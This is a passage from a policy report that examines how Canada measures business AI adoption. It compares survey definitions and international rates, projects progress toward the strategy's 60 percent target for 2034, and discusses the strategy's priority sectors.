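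The sample explains part of the difference. To study the economy as a whole, the Bank recruits firms according to their region's and industry's share of GDP, and Chawla and Arnburg say the survey isn't designed to represent the population of firms. Firms with fewer than 20 employees made up 41 percent of the sample, but about 91 percent of Canadian businesses. Around two-fifths of these small firms neither used AI nor planned to, compared with about a fifth of larger firms, so a sample that matched the actual mix of firms would have given a figure lower than 58 percent. The 29 percent figure would hardly change, because small and larger firms reported moderate or significant use at similar rates.

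The questionnaire probably pushed the answers up too. It first mentioned text generation and Microsoft Copilot, then asked leaders how often they used AI themselves. About 70 percent did so in a typical week. The question about their firm came after that, when AI tools were fresh in their minds, and it offered "very infrequent use" as an answer. A leader whose staff had tried a chatbot twice could accurately choose that answer, but would have had to choose yes or no on Statistics Canada's form.

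If so, the yes-or-no question is stricter in practice than on paper. A business can count itself as an adopter for one trivial use, but many light users apparently answer no. Even the share of firms reporting moderate use or more in the Bank's survey is higher than any share Statistics Canada has measured. The size of this effect is uncertain. With only 314 firms, a figure like 29 percent could easily be off by five points, and leaders who agree to take part in a central bank's survey may run more modern firms than average.

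Chawla and Arnburg compare their results with a Statistics Canada figure of about 15 percent, which they describe in one place as adoption and in another as the share of firms planning to use AI. The second description is correct; the adoption rate available when the Bank ran its survey was 12.2 percent.

### KPMG's 93 percent

The highest figure comes from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which sells advice on adopting AI. KPMG Canada (2025) surveyed 753 business leaders online between 15 August and 3 September 2025, and 93 percent said their organizations were using AI "in some form", up from 61 percent a year earlier. Every respondent came from a business with at least $50 million in annual revenue, and nearly two-thirds came from businesses with more than $500 million. The survey therefore excluded the typical Canadian business, which has a handful of employees.

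Company size cannot fully explain the gap. Statistics Canada found an adoption rate of only 27.8 percent among businesses with 100 or more employees, more than half a year after KPMG's survey. Most of KPMG's companies have far more than 100 employees, but the survey's wording must also account for much of the gap. "In some form" includes use by the finance department, recruiters and anyone testing a tool, and a senior executive in a company of 5,000 people can almost always think of an example.

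KPMG also asked organizations how far along they were with generative AI. Thirty-one percent had fully integrated it across their core operations and workflows, 32 percent had partly done so, 20 percent were at an early stage and 17 percent were still experimenting. Only 2 percent of respondents reported a return on the investment so far. In its comments on the national strategy, KPMG Canada (2026) compared the 60 percent target with the 31 percent figure and left out the 93 percent figure. This was sensible, but it still compares the country's largest companies with a target for all businesses.

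A survey for the federal Privacy Commissioner found that the share of businesses using AI "for business operations" had risen from 6 to 16 percent, mostly for routine administrative work, according to the Western Standard. "Business operations" is broader than Statistics Canada's "producing goods or delivering services", yet the two results are close. Dropping the reference to production therefore doesn't by itself bring the rate near 60 percent. Counting slight or experimental use and leaving out small firms each raise it far more.

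| What a firm must do to count | Share of firms | Period | Source | Points still to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make significant use of AI in production or services | 8% | December 2025 | Chawla and Arnburg | 52 |
| Use AI for business operations | 16% | 2025 | Western Standard | 44 |
| Answer yes to any use in production or services | 19.2% | Spring 2026 | Statistics Canada | 41 |
| Make at least moderate use in production or services | 29% | December 2025 | Chawla and Arnburg | 31 |
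| Fully integrate generative AI (revenue of $50 million or more) | 31% | Summer 2025 | KPMG Canada | 29 |
| Make any use in production or services, pilots included | 58% | December 2025 | Chawla and Arnburg | 2 |
| Use AI in some form (revenue of $50 million or more) | 93% | Summer 2025 | KPMG Canada | none |

Under the definition near the bottom of the table that includes pilots, the government could announce success within a year or so. The strategy's looser wording would allow this. At the other end, the OECD projection counts only regular, intensive use. The nearest Canadian equivalents are the Bank's categories of moderate and significant use, which put the starting point somewhere between 8 and 29 percent. Reaching 60 percent on that definition would be a real change in how Canadian businesses work. On Statistics Canada's definition, 60 percent would mean that most employers consider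 AI part of what they do for customers, which would be substantial but would show little about how much they use it.

### The survey ends and TechStat begins

Statistics Canada can no longer settle the matter by repeating its old question, because it has ended the survey that asked it. It carried out the last round in summer 2026 and published the results that August. In *Delivering trusted data through change*, the agency attributes its programme cuts to reductions in the federal Budget 2025 and a government-wide spending review, and says it is dropping surveys where it can get the data in other ways. Gruske, in *StatCan releases final survey on Canadian businesses*, gives the same reasons for the end of this survey.

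On 25 May 2026, two days before the 19.2 percent figure came out, a coalition of non-profit organizations tried to save the survey by writing to Mélanie Joly, the industry minister. Their letter, Imagine Canada's *Cancellation of the Canadian Survey of Business Conditions* (2026), explained that the survey's large sample gave them detailed local data they could not get elsewhere. They proposed running it twice a year instead of four times, which they estimated would still save about $1 million annually. AI adoption was not among their concerns, but their compromise would have preserved the only series that matches the government's baseline, for a very small sum compared with the hundreds of millions in the strategy.

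The replacement is TechStat, a programme that Statistics Canada launched at the end of 2025 to measure AI and other new technology. The budget that led to the cuts also funded TechStat, with $25 million over six years and $4.5 million annually, according to CUPE's *Budget 2025*. The Dais, a policy institute, points out that the $25 million was redirected within Statistics Canada. Business figures are due from 2027.

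*TechStat*, Statistics Canada's outline of the programme, describes plans to measure more than whether businesses use AI. The agency intends to measure how they use it, what benefits and difficulties they find, and how it changes jobs and workplaces. It will also study how the use of technology relates to productivity, and it plans to publish data once or twice a year. This would meet part of Deonandan's demand for evidence on outcomes, and a statistical agency is a reasonable second best to the observatory he proposed.

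The outline doesn't include the wording of the business questions, a commitment to continue the series of 6.1, 12.2 and 19.2 percent, or any mention of how the agency would handle a break in it. To produce comparable figures, the agency would have to cover employers of all sizes, count each one once, and ask about AI use in producing goods or delivering services over 12 months, preferably with the same three examples and before any other question about AI. Changing any of these could move the rate by more than a year's real growth. If Statistics Canada asked in 2027 about AI "in any part of the business" and got 35 percent, nobody could tell how much of the 16-point rise since 2026 came from greater use of AI and how much from the change in the question.

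Statisticians usually deal with such a break by running the old and new surveys side by side for at least one round to measure the difference and adjust for it. The last round of the old survey took place before the first business figures from TechStat, and it also covered only planned use. The remaining option is to include the old question in the new survey, perhaps for a random half of the sample. If the agency does that in 2027, the government can still measure its progress from 12.2 percent. Otherwise, it will have to choose a new baseline after seeing the new numbers.

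## How far Canada lags other countries

The claim that Canada has a "major adoption gap" is based on one comparison. The Government of Canada says about 8 percent of Canadian SMEs use AI, compared with 29 to 42 percent in the Nordic countries, 26 percent in Germany and 18 percent in France. It gives no source or year for these figures. Most match published statistics, but the Canadian figure appears to be two years older than the European ones.

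### Where the numbers come from

The 8 percent almost certainly comes from Statistics Canada's Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use, which is conducted every two years and is separate from the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions. In the 2023 edition, about 8 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI, which put Canada 24th of 28 OECD countries, according to the Business Council of Alberta's *Are Canadians using AI at work?* (2025). Statistics Canada's *Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use, 2023* (2024) gives 7 percent for firms with five or more employees, including 26 percent of large firms, 8 percent of medium-sized firms and 6 percent of small firms. The OECD uses this survey for its international tables, and in 2026 its latest Canadian figure was still for 2023.

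The strategy puts AI adoption at 8 percent for SMEs and 12 percent for all businesses because the two figures come from different surveys, taken more than a year apart. The 8 percent covers large firms as well as SMEs.

The European figures fit the 2025 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 25.97 percent of German firms with ten or more employees used AI in that survey. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports 42 percent for Denmark, 37.8 percent for Finland and 35 percent for Sweden. The 29 percent at the bottom of the Nordic range probably belongs to Norway or Iceland, which are outside the EU. France's 18 percent also fits 2025 better than any earlier year, because its rate in 2024 was 9.9 percent.

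These rates cover all firms with ten or more employees, not just SMEs, but this makes little difference because few firms are large. In Germany, the rate for firms with 10 to 49 employees was 23 percent, only three points below the rate for all firms with ten or more. The difference in years matters much more, since the EU average rose from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

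If the government had used 2023 figures for every country, Canada would have been level with the EU average. It would have been ahead of France (5.9 percent) and Italy (5.1 percent) and behind Germany (11.6 percent), based on figures in the G7's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*. This comparison makes Canada look slightly better than it was. Canadian firms answered the survey between November 2023 and March 2024 about the whole of 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading quickly, and 73 percent of those using AI used generative AI. If other European countries survey firms in the spring, as Finland does, their 2023 figures missed most of that year's growth. Canada was therefore probably a few points behind Europe in 2023, but far less than 18 points behind Germany.

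The ranking of 24th probably has the same flaw. The OECD average for 2023 was 8.7 percent (OECD, 2026), and a country that close to the average would not normally be fifth from the bottom. The ranking probably compared Canada's 2023 figure with newer figures for most other countries.

The government had more recent figures available. The G7 blueprint, produced under Canada's 2025 presidency, puts adoption among "smaller companies" in Canada at about 12.5 percent. It also reports 17.9 percent for firms with 100 or more employees. That is 1.9 times the rate for firms with 5 to 19 employees, which implies a rate of about 9 percent for the latter. These figures come from the same spring 2025 survey as the 12.2 percent baseline.

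### Why the surveys don't line up

Even when updated, the Canadian figure isn't comparable with the European ones. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and excludes finance. It asks firms about a set of technologies, which the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025) lists as text mining, speech recognition, language generation, image recognition, machine learning for data analysis, process automation, and autonomous robots and vehicles. A firm that uses any of them for any purpose counts as an adopter. Ireland's Central Statistics Office, which reported a rate of 20.2 percent for 2025, describes this as using AI "in some capacity".

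A furniture maker whose bookkeeper uses an AI tool to chase invoices would therefore count as an AI user in Germany but could fairly answer no in Canada. The European list probably also raises adoption rates by reminding respondents of tools they might not think of as AI, whereas Canadian respondents see a long list only after answering yes.

Leaving out the smallest firms also usually raises a country's rate. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that SMEs trailed large firms in AI adoption in every European country studied. The effect may be small in Canada. Firms with 5 to 19 employees were below the national rate there in spring 2025, so dropping the very smallest firms would not necessarily raise the rate.

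Japan's rank in the G7 depends heavily on how AI use is defined. It ranked second on national figures for 2024, with 18.4 percent, but its survey counts firms that have introduced connected devices or AI to collect and analyse data. When Filippucci and colleagues estimated AI use in core business functions on a comparable basis, Japan ranked last with 1.9 percent. The United States ranked first with 6.1 percent, although it was second from last on national figures, with 6.2 percent. All G7 countries were within about four points of each other on this stricter measure, so Canada can't have been far behind any other member.

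Surveys that ask looser questions report higher AI use in both Canada and Europe. The Future Skills Centre, a federally funded research body, cites estimates for Canadian small and medium-sized businesses of 39 to 66 percent from the Business Development Bank of Canada and 71 percent from Microsoft. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42 percent of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies said in an EU survey that they used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps to organize work. Most of them described their use as limited and experimental. Comparing Microsoft's 71 percent with Eurostat's 20 percent, which comes from a stricter question, would make Canada appear far ahead of the EU.

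### Canada and Europe in the same year

The technology survey that produced the 8 percent figure is the fairest basis for comparing Canada with Europe. It defines AI in almost the same words as Ireland's statistics office, it counts AI use outside production, and the OECD publishes its results alongside Eurostat's. Its results are old, but the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions gives some idea of how adoption has changed since.

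That survey's rate doubled between spring 2024 and spring 2025. If the rate in the technology survey also doubled, it rose from 8 to about 16 percent. The table compares the 2025 European rates with both the strategy's 8 percent and this estimate.

| | Firms using AI, 2025 | Lead over Canada at 8% | Lead over Canada at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU average | 20% | 12 points | 4 points |
| France (strategy's figure) | 18% | 10 points | 2 points |
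| Germany | 26% | 18 points | 10 points |
| Sweden | 35% | 27 points | 19 points |
| Finland | 38% | 30 points | 22 points |
| Denmark | 42% | 34 points | 26 points |

The 16 percent is a rough estimate. Rounding in the original 8 percent alone means it could be anywhere from 15 to 17 percent, and use in marketing or administration may have grown faster or slower than use in production. But the survey for the Privacy Commissioner, which asked about AI in business operations generally, also found 16 percent in 2025. On this evidence, Canada was about four points behind the EU average. That average had risen by 6.5 points over the previous year, so Canada was roughly seven months behind.

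Canada already lagged in 2021, when 4 percent of its businesses used AI and it ranked 20th in the OECD, according to The Dais' *Only four per cent of businesses in Canada report using artificial intelligence* (2023). The EU average that year was 7.7 percent, according to data.europa.eu, and Denmark led with 24 percent. Adoption has since multiplied in both Canada and the EU, but Canada seems to have stayed a few points behind the EU average.

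Canada may be falling further behind the leaders. In spring 2026, 55 percent of Finnish firms used AI, 17 points more than a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Canada's rate rose from 12.2 to 19.2 percent over the same year. Scaled to the European definition as before, that is about 25 percent, so Finland's lead would have grown from 22 points to about 30. Eurostat's 2026 averages, due in mid-December if it keeps to its 2025 timetable, will show whether Canada has gained on Europe as a whole.

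### Level with the United States

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has been the closest to Canada's in wording, because it also asked about AI in producing goods or services. It covers the two weeks before each interview, while Canada's covers 12 months, which should make the American rate somewhat lower. The G7 blueprint gives a US rate of 9.25 percent for June 2025, when Canada's was 12.2 percent. Canada's longer period could account for some or all of its lead, but these figures do not show Canada lagging the United States.

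By 2026 the American rate was much higher, staying between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The rate had nearly doubled in six months and then hardly moved for five, which suggests that the survey question changed more than American business did. The Census Bureau appears to have widened the question late in 2025 from AI use in production to use in any business function. If so, the new American figures cover more kinds of use than Canada's 19.2 percent, and the two countries' rates are still about even.

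Among businesses with 100 or more employees, 27.8 percent used AI in Canada, compared with 83 percent in Finland. In the United States, the rate was about 32 percent for businesses with 100 to 249 employees and 37 percent for those with 250 or more.

Asking about AI use in production probably exaggerates these gaps. In the 2023 technology survey, 26 percent of large Canadian firms reported using AI, but only 17.9 percent did in the 2025 survey, which asked about production. Even so, these figures don't suggest that Canada lags mainly because of its small firms, although the strategy's emphasis on SMEs implies that it does. Small firms trail large ones in other countries too. Across the OECD, 17.4 percent of small firms used AI in 2025, against 52 percent of large ones.

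Chawla and Arnburg compare countries on the loosest definition, citing a survey in which about 70 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used at least one AI technology. Their own Canadian figure of 58 percent includes pilots but is limited to production and services, so part of the 12-point difference probably comes from the wording again.

Canada lags, but by much less than the strategy suggests. It is far behind the Nordic countries under any reasonable adjustment of the figures, clearly behind Germany, slightly behind the European average and about level with the United States. Solomon was right to call Canada a laggard if the standard is Denmark or Finland, but Geist is closer to the truth if the standard is the typical rich country. The strategy leaves out the comparison with the United States, which arguably matters most because Canada trades mostly with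 that country.

### Use by individuals

The government also ranks Canada 15th for individual AI use, at a "respectable" 37 percent, behind countries including the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Norway. Again it names no source. The most likely source is Microsoft's series on AI diffusion, which has put the same three countries at the top. Microsoft estimates use from data its software collects, not from surveys, and adjusts for each country's devices and internet access.

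According to separate household figures from the OECD, an average of 36.8 percent of people in its member countries used generative AI tools in 2025 (ITIF, 2026). That is almost exactly the strategy's figure for Canada, but the match may be a coincidence because the two methods are so different. In the OECD data, use varies much more by age than by country. Three-quarters of students aged 16 and over had used the tools, compared with 14 percent of people aged 55 to 75.

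In *From Hype to Output*, a C.D. Howe Institute paper, Wyonch (2026) counts Canadians among the world's most frequent users of generative AI but describes business use as limited. If she is right, unfamiliarity with AI explains less of the business lag than the strategy suggests, because many of the people who run and staff Canadian firms already use the technology.

### Targets in other countries

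The EU also has a target, adopted in 2022, for 75 percent of its enterprises to use cloud computing, big data analysis or AI by 2030. A firm counts if it uses any one of the three, so the EU could meet its target with AI adoption well below the 60 percent Canada is aiming for.

France has a similar target. Under a plan called Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI"), announced in July 2025, the government wants all large companies, 80 percent of small and medium-sized ones and half of very small ones to use AI by 2030. France sets a separate figure for each size of firm, so a rise among its many very small businesses can't hide a failure among larger ones, as it could under Canada's single figure.

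## Whether 60 percent by 2034 is demanding

Business AI adoption in Canada tripled in two years, to 19.2 percent in spring 2026. If it keeps rising by as many percentage points a year, it will reach 60 percent before 2034. Deonandan describes the target as "made for the headlines", and a fivefold increase does sound bold, but recent growth makes it look less so. The main reason to doubt that Canada will reach the target is that 40 percent of businesses said in 2026 that AI was not relevant to them.

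Two of the projections below are forecasts by the Business Data Lab. The rest are unofficial calculations made for this report from Statistics Canada's spring rates for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and they assume that the agency keeps asking the same question.

### The pace required

From the baseline of 12.2 percent, adoption has to rise by 47.8 points in nine years, or 5.3 points a year. From the 2026 figure, it has to rise by 40.8 points in eight years, or 5.1 points a year. Adoption rose by 6.1 points in the year to spring 2025 and by 7.0 points the year after. At the average of those two rates, about 6.5 points a year, it would pass 60 percent in the middle of 2032. Canada would still reach the target on time if growth were a fifth slower than that average. All of this growth came before the strategy, since the 2026 survey closed a month before the launch.

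A line drawn through more years gives a much lower figure. *Canada's Economy Is Fragile* (2025), from the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's Business Data Lab, fits a line to data from 2021 to 2025. The line rises by only 2.6 percentage points a year, which would put adoption at about 36 percent in 2034. But it also gives 15.5 percent for 2026, well below the actual 19.2 percent, and the Lab had to join two different surveys to draw it. Adoption probably won't follow a straight line anyway.

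### If adoption follows an S-curve

The OECD economists assumed that AI would spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as new technologies usually do. Growth is fastest when there are plenty of users to learn from and plenty of firms still to persuade. The standard formula for this S-shaped path is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

P(t) is the share of firms using the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The speed of adoption is r, and m is the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

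A simpler way to use the formula is to divide the share of firms using AI by the share that have yet to adopt it. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by the same factor every year. If every firm could eventually adopt, the ratio grew 71 percent, from 0.139 (12.2 to 87.8) in 2025 to 0.238 (19.2 to 80.8) in 2026. At 60 percent adoption the ratio is 1.5 (60 to 40), which it would reach in about three and a half years, in late 2029, if it kept growing 71 percent a year. With a ceiling of 75 percent, the same method has adoption reaching 60 percent in the summer of 2030.

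With no ceiling, the ratio would have to grow by only 26 percent a year to reach the target in spring 2034. Growth could slow a lot and still meet that pace, but it has already fallen from 114 percent in the year to spring 2025 to 71 percent the year after. Because of that slowdown, an S-curve that passes exactly through all three adoption rates levels off at only 29 percent. This is not a serious forecast, since changing each rate by less than a point, about the surveys' margin of error, can remove the ceiling altogether. Three data points therefore reveal little about where the curve will flatten.

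| Assumption | Spring 2027 | Passes 60% | Spring 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at the average of the last two years | 26% | Mid-2032 | 72% |
| S-curve at the latest year's speed, no ceiling | 29% | Late 2029 | 95% |
| S-curve at the latest year's speed, ceiling of 75% | 28% | Summer 2030 | 73% |
| S-curve at the latest year's speed, ceiling of 60% | 28% | Never | 59% |
| S-curve through all three years | 24% | Never | 29% |
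| Business Data Lab's slow curve from 2024 | 25% | Late 2030 | 85% |

The last row is a forecast from Business Data Lab's *Prompting Productivity* (2024), made two years before the strategy. It contains a fast curve, on which half of Canadian businesses would use generative AI by 2027, and a slow one, on which they would do so by 2030. The slow curve gives about 13 percent for 2025 and 19 percent for 2026, very close to what Statistics Canada found. The match is partly luck, because the Lab was forecasting generative AI for any purpose and started the slow curve at 9 percent, when only 6.1 percent of businesses were using AI in production. Still, the slow curve is the nearest thing to a forecast of adoption without the strategy, and it passes 60 percent more than three years before the 2034 target date.

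The Chamber also made a more cautious forecast of 17 to 18 percent adoption in 2026, according to the Medicine Hat & District Chamber of Commerce's *The Big Questions about AI and Canadian Business*. The actual figure was slightly higher.

### The 40 percent who see no use for it

The three S-curves at the latest year's speed give almost the same figure for 2027 but very different ones for 2034, so the 2034 figure depends mostly on the ceiling. In Statistics Canada's spring 2026 survey, 40.0 percent of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If none of them ever adopts it, the ceiling is 60 percent, and Canada can meet the target only if every other business uses AI. A curve with that ceiling reaches 59 percent in 2034.

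Even that is optimistic, because in spring 2026 only about a third of the businesses that had not called AI irrelevant were using it. If that share rose to four-fifths by 2034, the proportion of all businesses calling AI irrelevant would still have to fall from 40 to 25 percent for the national adoption rate to reach 60 percent.

The group does seem to be shrinking. Each summer from 2024 to 2026, Statistics Canada asked businesses whether they planned to use AI in the next 12 months, and asked those with no plans for their reasons. Multiplying the two answers gives the share of all businesses that had no plans and called AI irrelevant:

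| Summer | No plans to use AI | Of those, "not relevant" | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 71.8% | 74.2% | 53% |
| 2025 | 66.7% | 78.1% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52.7% | 79.1% | 42% |

The first row comes from Bryan, Sood and Johnston's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2024), the second from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) and the third from HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook* (2026). The same reasoning would have put the ceiling at 48 percent on the 2025 figures and at 58 percent a year later. A ten-point rise in a year suggests the ceiling isn't really a fixed limit, but one large drop after a year of almost no change is weak evidence that the rise will continue.

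The share of businesses with no plans to use AI fell by 14 points between 2025 and 2026. The share with plans rose by almost 11 points, and the share that were unsure rose by 3 points, to 22 percent. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) drew attention to the 52.7 percent that still have no plans, but the unsure firms matter as much for the target. If every unsure firm and every firm with plans adopted AI, the adoption rate would be 47 percent. The other 13 points needed to reach 60 percent would have to come from businesses that now have no plans to use it.

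The steady 74 to 79 percent in the middle column is little guide to how high adoption can go. Statistics Canada's *Digital Technology and Internet Use, 2012* (2013) reported that 87 percent of firms used the Internet, and that 76 percent of those that did not said they did not need it. Firms that have not adopted a technology tend to give this reason even when few of them are left.

### What firms planned and what they did

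In both 2024 and 2025, more businesses went on to use AI than had planned to. In summer 2024, 10.6 percent planned to use it within a year, and by the following spring 12.2 percent had. In summer 2025, 14.5 percent planned to use it, and 19.2 percent later did. The share with plans is now 25.2 percent. If use exceeds plans by as many percentage points as in either of those years, adoption will be between 27 and 30 percent in spring 2027. For that date, this is slightly above the straight line and well above the curve that eventually levels off at 29 percent.

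This assumes that firms already using AI say yes when asked about the coming year. *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, by Statistics Canada economists Li and Liu, instead describes the 14.5 percent as "additional" to the 12.2 percent already using AI. If so, firms expected an adoption rate of nearly 27 percent by 2026, and the actual rate fell far short.

The figures by industry suggest that Li and Liu are wrong on this point. In information and cultural industries, 35.6 percent of businesses used AI in spring 2025, and 38.6 percent had plans that summer to use it. If the planners were all new users, about 74 percent should have been using AI a year later. The actual figure was 42.3 percent, close to the 38.6 percent with plans. The yes, no and unsure answers to the question about plans also add up to 100 percent, so current users have no separate category.

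In the same comparison, AI use grew more than expected in industries that already use it a lot. In finance and insurance, 31.5 percent of businesses planned to use AI and 40.4 percent ended up using it. But planned and later use were both 9.2 percent in construction, and almost equal in wholesale trade (7.8 and 7.9 percent) and agriculture (4.9 and 4.5 percent). Meeting the target also requires more adoption in other industries like these.

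Bryan and colleagues warn against comparing one quarter directly with another because Statistics Canada surveys different businesses each time. The 1.6-point gap in the first year could be partly chance. The 4.7-point gap in the second year is too large for that, but it does not show that any particular firm changed its mind.

Businesses have also planned to adopt technology far more than they did. Industry Canada's *Review of Statistics Canada Survey* includes a spring 2000 poll in which about six in ten firms without a website expected to have one within a year. If they had been typical and had followed through, around 70 percent of all firms would have had a website in 2001. The actual share rose from 26 to 28.6 percent.

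### Websites, online buying and the Internet

In that review, the federal industry department used an S-curve to argue that Canadian e-commerce was on the threshold of "hypergrowth". The technologies it examined were about as common then as AI is now, so their later history is a useful test.

| Share of private-sector firms that | 1999 | 2002 | 2007 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the Internet | 52.8% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 89% |
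| Had a website | 21.7% | 31.5% | 41.4% | 46% |
| Bought online | 13.8% | 31.7% | 48.5% | 47% |
| Sold online | 10.1% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 13% |

The 1999 figures come from Industry Canada's review, the 2002 and 2007 figures from a Statistics Canada table (2008), and the 2013 figures from Statistics Canada's *Digital technology and Internet use, 2013* (2014). The share of firms with a website started slightly above AI's present 19.2 percent and rose about 20 points in eight years. AI adoption has to rise about twice as much in the same time to reach the target. Online buying grew faster than websites did but stopped just short of half of all firms.

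Online buying also shows that the limit on adoption can be lower than firms' own answers suggest. Of the businesses that neither bought nor sold online in 2002, 48 percent thought their goods or services were unsuited to online trade, according to Statistics Canada's *Electronic commerce and technology* (2003). Those that did were at most a third of all firms, which would have left room for two-thirds to trade online.

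Online selling barely spread, partly because so many firms gave it up. Of the firms that sold online in 2001 and answered the survey again in 2002, 43 percent had stopped. If firms quit AI at a similar rate, that would hold down adoption too, because a firm that stops using AI drops out of the count after a year. There is little sign of this yet. In summer 2025, only 1.5 percent of businesses with no plans to use AI said it had failed to meet their expectations.

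The comparison somewhat understates adoption of the older technologies, because the 2012 and 2013 surveys included firms with no employees and the AI survey does not. Among firms with ten or more employees, 80 percent had a website in 2012. Wireless communications also spread widely, rising from 51 percent of firms to 77 percent in the seven years to 2007, according to Statistics Canada's *Electronic commerce and technology* (2008). Cloud computing has grown slowly, from 45 percent of businesses with five or more employees in 2021 to 48 percent in 2023 (Statistics Canada's technology survey).

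AI seems more like Internet access than a website, because a firm can buy it ready-made, find uses for it later, and often get it through an update to software it already has. But the survey counts only AI that helps to produce goods or deliver services, and finding such a use takes more thought than opening an account. Canada seems more likely than not to pass 60 percent by 2034 even without the strategy, though the history of websites and online buying is a good reason not to be confident.

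### What the target can show about policy

If that is right, reaching 60 percent would show very little about whether the strategy worked, because adoption could get there by 2032 even if the programmes changed nothing. Missing the target would be more informative, since it would suggest that adoption had hit a limit that the programmes failed to raise. The share of businesses that call AI irrelevant may be a better early sign of whether the strategy is working than the adoption rate, because the government says it wants to change that share.

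Measuring the strategy's effect would require knowing what adoption would have been without it. The government could publish a forecast now and compare it with the outcome, but the projections for 2034 range from 29 to 95 percent, so this comparison could not detect an effect of a few points. Comparing Canada with countries where adoption had followed a similar path would help, because global changes such as better or cheaper AI would affect them all. But those countries have their own AI programmes, and their surveys use different questions.

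The effect of a single programme is much easier to measure. Counting how many supported firms use AI would exaggerate the effect, because firms that apply for help are often those that would have adopted AI anyway. If a programme has more eligible applicants than it can fund, the government could choose among them by lottery and later survey both the firms it chose and those it didn't. It could also introduce a programme in some regions a year before others.

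If, to use invented numbers, 70 percent of the lottery's winners and 55 percent of its losers use AI two years later, the programme has added 15 adopters for every 100 firms it supported, not 70. At that rate, supporting 20,000 firms would add 3,000 adopters. Canada has about 1.3 million small and medium-sized employers, so the national rate would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point, too little for a survey of 9,000 businesses to detect.

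## Which firms are meant to adopt AI, and what holds them back

Canada has about 1.3 million small and medium-sized employers, so raising adoption from 19.2 to 60 percent means bringing AI into roughly half a million more firms. Few of these can be large companies, because the Government of Canada counts 99 percent of businesses as micro, small or medium-sized. Those businesses employ 14.3 million people. The government also wants to concentrate on five priority sectors, but it chose them for their strategic value, and most of the new users will probably have to come from other industries.

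### Five sectors, chosen for other reasons

The government says Canada can "build and hold a global leadership position" in the five sectors. The table lists the government's reason for each, with figures for the closest matching industry in Statistics Canada's surveys.

| Priority sector | The government's reason | Planned to use AI, summer 2025 | Used AI, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | Strong research, a universal health system and a fast-growing life sciences industry | 23.2% | 9.2% or more |
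| Energy and natural resources | Large energy production and critical minerals that allies depend on | 3.4% | 9.2% or more |
| Transportation | A vast country that lives by trade and needs better logistics | 6.6% | 9.2% or more |
| Agriculture | One of the world's top agricultural exporters | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Manufacturing and robotics | Labour shortages and pressure to bring production home | 7.2% | 9.2% or more |
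| All businesses | | 14.5% | 19.2% |

The last column is vague because Statistics Canada's 2026 analysis gives rates only for the three industries with the highest adoption and the three with the lowest. The highest were information and culture (42.3 percent), finance and insurance (40.4) and professional services (32.4). The lowest were construction (9.2), wholesale trade (7.9) and the group that includes farming, forestry and fishing (4.5). Manufacturing, transportation, health and mining must therefore lie between 9.2 and 32.4 percent. The plans that Statistics Canada collected from businesses the summer before suggest that health is well up in that range and the other three are near the bottom. Even 9.2 percent would be a big increase for transportation, where Statistics Canada found only 1.8 percent of businesses using AI in spring 2025.

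Health is the one priority sector that was already doing well on AI adoption. *Canadian insurers lead on AI uptake as overall business adoption lags* (Recamara, 2026) lists it among the four sectors that led adoption between the springs of 2024 and 2025. Health also has many small employers, such as clinics, dental offices and daycares, so progress there would raise the national rate, though the government's reasons for choosing the sector have more to do with hospitals, research and public data.

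The other four are awkward choices for a government that wants to raise the adoption count, because a mine counts the same as a hair salon. If a sector had 1 percent of the country's employers, increasing its adoption from 10 to 100 percent would raise the national rate by 0.9 percentage points. Construction firms, shops and restaurants far outnumber mines and oil companies, but they aren't on the list. There may be good economic reasons to start with mines and factories anyway, but those would be reasons to choose a different target.

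The wording of Statistics Canada's question makes the mismatch worse. In spring 2025, 16.2 percent of manufacturers planned to adopt AI software within a year, but that summer only 7.2 percent planned to use AI in producing goods or delivering services. The gap was just as wide among wholesalers (20.4 and 7.8 percent) and retailers (16.0 and 5.7), while information and cultural industries had almost none (37.8 and 38.6). The two rounds had different respondents, but the pattern makes sense because a factory may use AI in its sales office, while a publisher uses it on the products it sells. The wording seems to lower the rate across all businesses by only a few points, but factories, wholesalers and shops could adopt a good deal of AI without raising it much.

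Manufacturers look more advanced when asked how much they use AI. About a quarter of those in Chawla and Arnburg's sample made moderate or significant use of AI in their operations, and more than a third used it infrequently or in pilots. The sample included only about 60 manufacturers, so these shares are rough. Natural resource firms reported the least use of any sector.

The share of manufacturers planning to use AI fell from 13.1 percent in summer 2024 to 7.2 percent a year later, the largest drop of any industry. Business Data Lab's *Business Insights Quarterly* (2026) reports that 10 percent of manufacturers planned to delay major investments because of American tariffs, twice the share among all businesses. But 7 percent planned to respond by investing in technology, compared with 3 percent of all businesses, so it is unclear whether tariffs raise or lower AI adoption in manufacturing.

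### Size, place and age

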